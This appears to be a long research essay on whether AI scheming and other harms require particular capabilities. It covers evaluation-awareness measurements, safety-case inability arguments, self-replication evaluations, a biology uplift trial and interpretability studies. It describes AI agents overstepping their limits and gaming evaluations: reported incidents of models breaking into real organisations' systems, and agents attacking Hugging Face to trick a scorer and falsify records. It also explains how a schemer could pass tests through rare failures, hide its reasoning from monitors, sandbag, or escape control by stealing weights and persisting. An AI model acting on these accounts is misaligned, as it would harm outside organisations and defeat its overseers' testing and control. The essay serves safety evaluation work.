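People also often assume that a schemer must be able to protect its goals from further training. In the usual story, it plays along with training for this reason. Carlsmith doubts that playing along would protect its goals. He imagines someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. They might end up obsessed with bricks. But a model could have reason to scheme even if its goals changed. It might want AIs in general to gain power, or expect later models to have similar goals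 anyway. So not every story about scheming requires a model to be able to protect its goals.

### Knowing about tests

Situational awareness follows from the task. A model can't deliberately play along with its training unless it knows something about that training. (Carlsmith also includes this knowledge in his definition, but it would follow anyway.)

The word "deliberately" matters here because a model can go from good behaviour to bad without ever knowing that it was in training. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and it learns to pursue gold of any kind. If all the gold in training is in coins, the model behaves perfectly. After its release, it starts taking people's gold jewellery.

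A schemer could pass tests without the separate ability to tell a particular test from real use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a "rare failure" strategy, in which a system acts on its hidden goals only once in, say, 10,000 opportunities. If evaluators run 400 tests and would notice any bad behaviour, this system has a 96% chance of passing all of them. In a million real uses with similar opportunities, it would misbehave about 100 times. The system has to know that people test AI systems and that the tests are limited, but it doesn't have to know whether it is being tested at any given moment.

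A system can therefore behave well in tests and badly afterwards without being able to tell whether it is being tested. The gold collector and the rare failure strategy are both examples, though only the second involves scheming.

### Planning without help

The broader definition of a schemer includes carrying out complex plans with many steps, but it does not require the system to do all the planning itself. People often picture a single AI that plans alone for months. The claim that a schemer must do all its own planning is based on experience of how systems manage long projects, and new systems could prove it wrong.

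A system that plans badly on its own might rely on written notes or on other AIs. Carlsmith gives the example of a GPT-6 that is too weak to escape human control but tries to influence the goals of GPT-7, which then influences GPT-8. He thinks this route is indirect and would face serious obstacles, such as human monitoring, but no single model in the chain would have to carry out the whole plan. The early part of a scheme may also need little planning, since "do what they reward until a good opportunity comes" is a short plan.

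A system may also need to write its reasoning down. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* separates scheming reasoning that a monitor could easily see from reasoning that the system disguises in its output or does without visible intermediate steps. A system that can only reason visibly can still scheme, but people have a much better chance of catching it. A schemer therefore needs hidden reasoning to evade a competent monitor, but not if nobody is reading its output.

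### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluators often measure the part of situational awareness called evaluation awareness, the ability to tell an evaluation from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Some are ordinary chats, and others show agents working with tools. The researchers gave each record to a model and asked whether it came from an evaluation.

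The wording of the question affects the answer, so they wrote or borrowed 20 versions. For each model, they used a fifth of the records to choose the set of up to five questions that worked best. A record's score is the fraction of those questions to which the model answers "evaluation". The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

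The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model did better than its older ones. So current models can recognise evaluations much better than chance when asked to.

There are several reasons not to read more into the scores than that. One is that they depended partly on which AI had written the replies. In a separate experiment with records of real use, that AI's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have made no difference. Every model judged the records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, which may reflect Claude's style more than the models' ability to recognise a test.

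The models also gave inconsistent answers. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation for the interaction, but it gave that answer at least 89% of the time for the same records when asked about the interaction's origin. It is hard to tell from this whether GPT-5.4 "knows" that these tasks are tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that most of the measures weren't correlated. Models spotted evaluations mostly by reacting to the format of benchmarks. A model might recognise a multiple-choice exam without understanding anything about its own situation. A schemer could still rely on this shortcut if all the safety tests looked like exams, because it would only have to behave well whenever something looked like an exam.

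### What a high score shows

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise a test unprompted, because a model that can't recognise one when asked directly is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they didn't test, and a scheming model would have a good reason to pretend that it couldn't tell.

The score doesn't measure how often a model thinks about being tested during ordinary work, or how it then behaves. Developers can look for this in the model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of openly mentioning a possible test rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model may have started noticing more tests, or it may have started mentioning what it already noticed. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of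 the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested.

Researchers can also look in a model's activations for information about whether a prompt is an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six open models and found that a simple classifier could separate evaluation prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The information is therefore present, whether or not it appears in the model's output.

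None of these measurements shows that a model is scheming. A model can recognise an evaluation without having a hidden plan, just as most students know they are taking an exam without plotting anything. In the comparison of 37 models, those better at spotting evaluations also tended to be less swayed by how a harmful request was framed (correlation −0.79).

A high score would not be enough for a schemer to get through testing either. A system that mistakes one test in 100 for real use, and misbehaves each time, would have only about a 2% chance of getting through 400 tests without being caught. The rare failure strategy, which doesn't involve recognising tests, had a 96% chance.

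### What the harm requires

A system that meets every requirement for scheming might still be harmless. A weak model could want power, know that it was being tested, play along, and then fail at everything it tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* therefore has a separate list of abilities for causing harm. It includes the familiar ones that people could also misuse, such as hacking and developing biological weapons. It adds three that are particularly relevant to schemers:

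- Sabotaging AI systems, for instance by weakening the controls on another model.
- Sabotaging AI research, for instance by faking results or leaving out bad ones.
- Persuading or coercing powerful people to take extreme actions.

A system could have all of these abilities and never scheme.

The paper calls scheming reasoning a prerequisite for "all harmful behaviors from scheming models". This is close to true by definition, because the phrase covers only models that scheme. The claim is much less informative about harm in general, which can also happen without scheming. As the paper acknowledges, someone with bad intentions could train a model to insert security flaws into software under certain conditions, even if the model could never have thought of the plan itself.

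One of the paper's scenarios shows how easy it is to confuse the two. An AI with very dangerous hacking skills deliberately does badly in its tests, so its developer classifies it as medium risk. The unacceptable outcome is the wrong classification. But evaluators who used poor prompts, or gave the model too little time, could make the same mistake even if the model wasn't underperforming deliberately.

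### Two incidents in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found "no evidence" that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying to complete their assigned exercise, and in most cases they wrongly believed that everything they encountered was simulated. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, which wasn't true.

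The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Anthropic says it assumed that this was part of the challenge, although it describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its actions might affect the real world, but talked itself out of the idea. One of its reasons was that the systems' clocks said 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.
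- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

A schemer needs situational awareness, but in most of these cases a lack of it caused the harm. The research model stopped because it worked out where it was. This makes it hard to treat low awareness as a sign of safety. The evidence is Anthropic's account of three isolated incidents involving its own models, and the company warns against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

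In the other incident, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

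The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and that this was the primary motive for about 60, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They also found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but rarely held back for either reason.

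These agents come closer to scheming than Anthropic's models did. They knew they were in a test, pursued an aim OpenAI hadn't intended, and planned together. But they don't seem to have been pursuing later power, which Carlsmith's definition requires. Wanting a high score for themselves doesn't fully explain their behavior either, because some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others, and the classifier found a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100. Still, helping others cheat on the same test is very different from planning to gain lasting power.

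The broader definition requires a system to conceal its aims from human oversight. Many agents intended to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they reasoned about fooling the automated scorer and rarely about hiding from people. This distinction is only slightly reassuring, because a falsified record would also mislead a person who relied on it.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 transcripts, and they say they may have missed clearer cases of deception. Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence of an agent's aims and of whether it has noticed a test.

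Still, one case is enough to refute the claim that an AI will break into a real organisation's systems against its developer's wishes only if it is scheming. If Anthropic's account is right, there have been three such cases. The Hugging Face attack is probably another, at least on Carlsmith's definition of scheming. The attack also counts against the picture of a lone planner, because the investigators thought the agents had together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

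Neither incident refutes the claim that an AI would have to scheme to take *lasting* control from people. Lasting control would require holding on to power after people noticed, or keeping them from noticing for a long time. The reports don't describe a serious attempt at either.

### What evaluators gain from the lists

Although these lists mix different kinds of requirement, they are practical because evaluators can use them before anyone has been harmed. Evaluators can test separately for the abilities that "loss of control" would depend on, even though no one can safely try it out in full.

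Researchers can measure a prerequisite for scheming before a scheming model causes harm, as they have with evaluation awareness. In 2023, Carlsmith listed situational awareness as a prerequisite. The next year, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had remarked during a task that somebody might be testing whether it was paying attention. Researchers have since built benchmarks for evaluation awareness and compared successive models. If they had waited until a scheming model caused harm, they would have had no earlier measurements to compare it with.

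Knowing the prerequisites can also help developers decide when to act. Carlsmith points out that before a model understands its situation, training will penalise a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the model's reward. Developers could look for such goals and train them away during this period, but afterwards the model might hide them by behaving as developers want. To use this approach, developers need to know roughly when situational awareness appears, even if they have never seen a schemer.

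An ability can be worth measuring for these purposes even if it isn't strictly necessary. A schemer using the rare failure strategy could do without recognising tests, but a schemer that did recognise them could act far more often without being caught. Strict necessity matters much more when a developer argues that a system is safe because it lacks the ability.

The incidents also suggest adding to the lists how often a model mistakes real use for a test. An AUROC doesn't show this, because it combines both kinds of error into one figure for how well the model separates the two. Li and colleagues' method could be a starting point, since it records every real conversation that a model labels as an evaluation. It might overestimate the rate, though, because asking a model about evaluations can make it more likely to see one. A better test would give the model a realistic task without mentioning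 evaluations and check whether it treats the consequences as real.

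## Ruling out a danger because a capability is missing

A developer who argues that a model can't cause some harm because it lacks an ability makes two claims. The necessity claim is that the harm requires the ability, and the inability claim is that the model doesn't have it. If both are true, the model won't cause the harm whatever its aims are, so the developer doesn't have to find out whether it is a schemer. That is much of the argument's appeal, because aims are very hard to check.

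The argument is most explicit in safety cases, structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. AI researchers borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation. *Safety Cases* calls this version an inability argument and sets a high bar for it. The model has to be incapable of causing the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Besides listing harmful strategies and designing proxy tasks, the developer has to show four things:

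- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means extra training on examples of people doing them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities when a model has them.
- The model won't acquire the abilities while it is in use.
- The red team can compete with likely attackers at thinking of strategies.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a hacking example in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the attack scenarios that need the least sophisticated abilities. In one, a model helps someone without technical expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity would. They argue that a model that can't do this is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This adds another necessity claim, that a model capable of the hard attacks would also be capable of the easy ones. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov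 at chess but couldn't say what checkmate is, so this claim is doubtful for machines.

The template requires the developer to list assumptions separately, for example that the test tasks are representative of real attacks. It also has a place for "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support a claim. Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release to deal with them.

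### Testing for the harm itself

A trivial necessity claim is useless here, as it was for ruling out a break-in, because testing for the ability would mean testing for the harm itself. Evaluators must be able to measure the ability safely, before any harm occurs.

Developers sometimes choose an ability that is close to the harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, includes a threshold called CB-2 for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, this threshold used to cover models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3, it has covered models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification rather than a substantive change.

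The new wording describes most of the harm, but the necessity claim still isn't trivial, because the model has to be able to do the specialists' work itself. A team that already has most of the specialists might need a model only to replace the one it lacks. A developer could correctly report that a model is below this threshold without ruling out that it would let such a team succeed. Evaluators also still need proxy tasks, because nobody can safely test the whole process.

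### Other routes and outside help

The necessity claim is false if the harm can be done another way, such as with the stolen password in the break-in example. Often, though, the model gets the missing ability from somewhere else. A model that is bad at arithmetic can run a calculator program, and one that can't make a convincing phone call can pay a person to make it. Other models can also help, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another.

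In these cases, the necessity claim is false if it means that the model itself must have the ability, because the harm can happen even when the model lacks it. If the claim means only that the model and its helpers must have the ability between them, it can still be true, but the evaluators should have tested them together.

Testing everything together is difficult because people keep building better tools. One such tool is a scaffold, which is software built around a model, much like the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in late 2024 the best publicly available scaffolds raised average success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with minimal support. AISI also spent two weeks improving its own scaffold for cyber tasks, and the same model's score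 rose by nearly ten percentage points.

### How a test can miss an ability

A model can fail a test of an ability it has if the elicitation was weak. *Safety Cases* treats fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best check currently available. If a model still fails after training on many worked examples, it probably can't do the task, at least in the way the examples show. But there may be too few examples, the training may go wrong, or the model may have a different method that nobody demonstrated. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability, because reinforcement can reward only what the model happens to try.

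A simpler mistake is to stop the test too early. Evaluators normally limit how many tokens an agent can use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes what happened when researchers raised the limit. In one cyber test, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. No model could complete a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

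The token limit also affected estimates of the longest task a model could complete with an 80% chance of success. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. An evaluator who used the lower limit and ruled out a harm because it needed two hours of skilled work would have been wrong about this model.

Evaluators can keep raising the token limit until the score stops improving. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit, so more tokens would probably not have helped. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound.

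A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that some models can sandbag subtly when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

*Safety Cases* recommends testing easier versions of each task to show a margin of safety. If a model fails even these, a slightly better scaffold probably won't make it dangerous. This guards well against weak elicitation but less well against sandbagging, since a model that fails hard tasks on purpose can fail easy ones too.

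### How much risk is left

Both claims can be nearly right and still leave a substantial risk. Suppose that, after testing, there is a 5% chance that a model has the ability and the evaluators missed it. If it has the ability, there is a 20% chance that it will cause the harm. If it doesn't, there is still a 1% chance, because of other routes and outside help. The total risk is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0100 + 0.0095 = 0.0195,

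or 1.95%. Almost half of this comes from the necessity claim being imperfect. Changing the assumptions shows how much each kind of improvement would help:

| Chance the ability was missed | Chance of harm without the ability | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.95% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.19% |
| 0% | 1% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

Better testing alone can't reduce the risk below 1%. *Safety Cases* gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. To meet that standard, a developer would need much better evidence that the harm requires the ability.

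The 5% also depends on how likely people thought the ability was before the test. Suppose the test detects the ability 88% of the time, and a model without it always fails. If the chance that the model had the ability was 30% beforehand, the chance after a failed test is about 5% by Bayes' theorem. If the starting chance is 80% because similar models already have the ability, a failed test lowers it only to 32%, and the total risk is about 7.2%. The same test result therefore becomes less reassuring as other models improve.

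These numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to justify any of them. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. But even rough numbers can help a developer see which claim needs more work.

### Novices in a laboratory

One reassuring argument about biological weapons is that making a virus takes hands-on skill that novices lack. On this view, much of what biologists know is tacit knowledge, learned from a mentor at the bench rather than from written instructions. Even a chatbot that passes every written biology exam would therefore not be enough to let a novice make a virus.

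Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the procedures. One group could use the internet without language models, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

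The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models did seem to help with some of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

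This is weak evidence that the models were no help, because so few people in either group finished. If access to a model had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So a large benefit looks unlikely for these models and participants, but a moderate one is quite possible.

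The trial also bears on the claim about mentors. Over half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The task may well require someone to *show* you what to do, but apparently a video can do the showing. Five people completed the whole core sequence without a mentor or a language model. They must have acquired enough skill along the way, so the task can still require skill even though being a novice at the start doesn't rule out success. (The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work, so completing it doesn't show that someone could carry out a real project.)

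Before the trial, language models were outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks. The researchers planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but these figures overestimated both the benefit of the models and how well novices would do alone. One possible reason is that experts write the benchmark questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers, and the people using them were no more likely than those without them to request the right materials.

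AISI found a much larger effect on written plans. Non-experts with language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with a group using only the internet. The comparison is rough because these were separate studies with different tasks, but a written plan is evidently a poor measure of what a novice can carry out.

A written test can still help rule out a danger, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure probably won't help a novice much with it. Once a model passes, the test is no longer a reason to think the model is harmless, but as the trial shows, passing doesn't establish that the model helps in practice.

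The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial can't rule anything out for the much stronger models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. AISI reports from unpublished studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But in the randomised trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Without the details of AISI's studies, it is hard to say why the results differ.

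### Thresholds in system cards

Anthropic's safety policy originally relied heavily on ruling out dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with the lower ASL-2 protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds.

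Ruling out a danger this way became harder as models improved. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on a forum, examines the system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic had to decide whether the model was capable enough of autonomous work to need ASL-4 protections, but it did too well on the tests meant to rule this out. With one experimental scaffold, it achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a threshold of 100-fold. According to the critique, Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and an internal survey of 16 people, and described itself as being in a "gray zone".

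Anthropic may have been right that the model was below the threshold, since passing a proxy task doesn't prove that a model has the dangerous ability. But once a model passes, the best evidence that it lacks the ability is gone. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that the process behind the decision was breaking down.

Later cards rely partly on comparisons with other models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It makes a similar comparison in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release.

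A comparison like this doesn't need a necessity claim. If the new model can't do anything that the old one couldn't, it adds little danger, whatever the harm requires. The word "overall" is the weak point, because a model can be worse on average but better at one dangerous task. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, so an overall ranking can hide many exceptions. Anthropic also tests for specific dangers, which helps catch such exceptions. But the comparison can show only that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. If the old one was safe only because of its safeguards, the new one will need safeguards at least as good.

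Anthropic's policy now relies less on showing that models lack dangerous abilities. In February 2026, under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger a model poses by considering its capabilities and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has its notes on ASLs in an appendix. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted this kind of change because, if progress continued, models would eventually have the dangerous abilities and developers would have to argue that nobody could use those abilities to do serious harm.

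OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed that ruling out an ability still matters at the company. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites internal evaluations and expert assessments as the reasons the company cannot rule out critical cyber abilities. Acting on that uncertainty seems sensible, since failing to rule out an ability doesn't settle whether the model has it, and a wrong guess could cause serious harm.

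### Splitting self-replication into parts

Self-replication, in which a model copies itself across the internet, is another danger that evaluators can safely test only in parts. For AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), researchers adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards through what would have to happen first. They concluded that a model replicating on its own would need four abilities:

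- **Obtaining weights.** It can get a copy of the numbers that define it out of a controlled environment.
- **Replicating onto compute.** It can set itself up on new machines.
- **Obtaining resources.** It can get the money or computing power to run the copies.
- **Persistence.** It can keep its access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control for long periods.

At this level, the necessity claims are close to true by definition. A copy has to run somewhere, and a copy that people immediately switch off hasn't escaped their control. The claims are more likely to be wrong lower down the tree, where the researchers connect these abilities to 20 specific evaluations that a model could fail.

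AISI tested seven models in simulated environments. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model can reach 50% with only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt. Pass@10 is a suitably cautious measure for ruling out a danger because a model might get many chances, although in real life a failed attempt could alert someone.

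AISI concluded that, under its analysis of what replication involves, models that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously. If every route to replication in the tree requires a particular task, a model that can't do that task can't replicate. Otherwise, the failure rules out only the routes that require it.

For example, every model completely failed a test of getting past the identity checks that financial services use. AISI took this to mean that models would face significant barriers to using traditional financial systems *without human enablers*. The failure doesn't rule out getting money in other ways, and models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Similarly, a model whose weights have been published by its developer doesn't need to steal them, so failing tests of weight theft would be no reassurance.

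Some of the failures weren't good evidence of inability either. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A model that refuses in a simulation may still be able to do the task, and might do it in a real situation that it didn't mistake for a test or that seemed to justify it.

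Scores improved quickly. AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled to set up copies and maintain access to the machines. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, where it would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

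AISI's blog lists no newer post about RepliBench, so these published scores are more than a year old. In 2025, AISI already expected models to fail identity checks much less often as image generation improved. Anyone arguing that a current model can't self-replicate because it can't do one of these tasks would have to run the tests again.

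## Looking for the capacity inside the network

Interpretability is a more direct way than behavioural tests to check whether a model has a capacity. A researcher defines the capacity as an internal state that does a particular job, looks for that state in the network's activations, and changes it to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Researchers can look for a capacity inside the network only if the claim about it is specific enough. "A model that rhymes must understand poetry" gives them nothing to look for. "A model that rhymes must choose its rhyme word before it starts the line" predicts that the word can be identified from the network's internal state at that point, and that changing that state will change how the line ends.

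### Probes and interventions

After "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". After "I ate this", it should do the reverse. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the first of these prompts to explain how researchers look for a representation of grammatical number. As a simplified version, suppose that a network has two activations, *a* and *b*, which both equal 1 after "these" and −1 after "this". Suppose also that

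P(apples) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³ᵃ)

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A probe given only *a* can distinguish plural from singular perfectly, and so can one given only *b*.

An intervention changes an activation while the network runs. After "these", the network gives "apples" a probability of 95%. Changing *a* from 1 to −1 lowers this to 5%, but changing *b* has no effect, because *b* doesn't appear in the formula. Both activations carry the information, but the network uses only *a*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) connects this method to a standard account of causation, on which X directly causes Y only if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed.

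In real networks, researchers often take the new value from a run on a different input, as they did with Leela's chess positions. This is called activation patching.

An intervention on *a* can have no effect even when the network depends on *a*. If the network kept three copies of *a* and took a majority vote, changing any one copy would make no difference. So a failed intervention is usually weaker evidence than a successful one.

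### Does a rhyming model plan ahead?

A language model, which writes one token at a time, could produce a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could write most of the second line without regard to the ending and then pick a word that rhymes, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. The finished couplet might be the same either way.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to be improvising.

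To trace the computation, they built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then intervened on the original model:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and dropped the comparison that had led up to "rabbit".
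- When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the probability of the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break.
- When they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

The first result is the best evidence about how the model normally writes, because suppressing "rabbit" removed something the model was already using. Adding a feature shows that the line break *can* control the ending, which might be true even of a model that rarely used it that way.

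These experiments support the claim that Haiku planned some of its rhymes, but they don't show that rhyming requires planning. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed such features in the rest, or Haiku may sometimes rhyme without planning, which would make it a counterexample to the claim that rhyming requires planning. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes.

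### Planning in other models

The Haiku evidence came from a few examples in a model that outsiders can't examine. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at a single position. This changed the rhyme across the models, and they concluded that planning of this kind is "a universal mechanism".

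Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they probed, these probes did clearly better than probes using the activations one token later. In ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

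They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although with only five pairs of prompts the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same patch had almost no effect at any layer, and the models kept relying on the last word of the first line. A probe could read the rhyme information at the line break, but these two models didn't use it, as with *b* in the toy network.

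The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Maar and colleagues allow the plan to be at the last word of the first line, while Ma and Rui ask whether it has moved to the line break. But changing the representation of the last word isn't a good test of planning, because a model that improvised its rhymes without planning ahead would also switch rhymes. Two first lines that differ only in their last word can need different rhymes, so any model that rhymes reliably must be sensitive to that word.

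The words in the middle of the second line are more informative. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, the first line ends in "wing" and Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word, well before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line was leading towards it. Subject matter could explain some of this, since a line about a bird's wing might end in "sing" anyway. The steering comparison helps with this problem because the first line stays the same.

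There is fairly broad evidence that models write towards a rhyme, but the claim that a rhyming model must keep its plan at the line break looks false. Negative results like these need care, because patching too few attention heads can miss a mechanism spread over several. In Ma and Rui's work on Gemma, patching heads one at a time at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching the top five together produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. For Qwen and Llama, Ma and Rui replaced the whole activation at the line break, so they were less likely to miss such a mechanism.

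### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two groups of features in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Since numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, this method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

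This way of adding differs from the school method. The description has no step that represents a carried one, though the tracing method could have missed such a step. The last digits still affect the tens digit, as the earlier proof about carries requires. For example, with the same estimate of 92, a last digit of 9 would give 89.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method people teach, but the features showed that the model had used a different one. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of which capacity it used.

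Finding the features also led to a prediction that the model's sums alone would not have suggested. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in some academic citations. For example, the journal *Polymer* started in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model works out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

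### Two ways to track the cups

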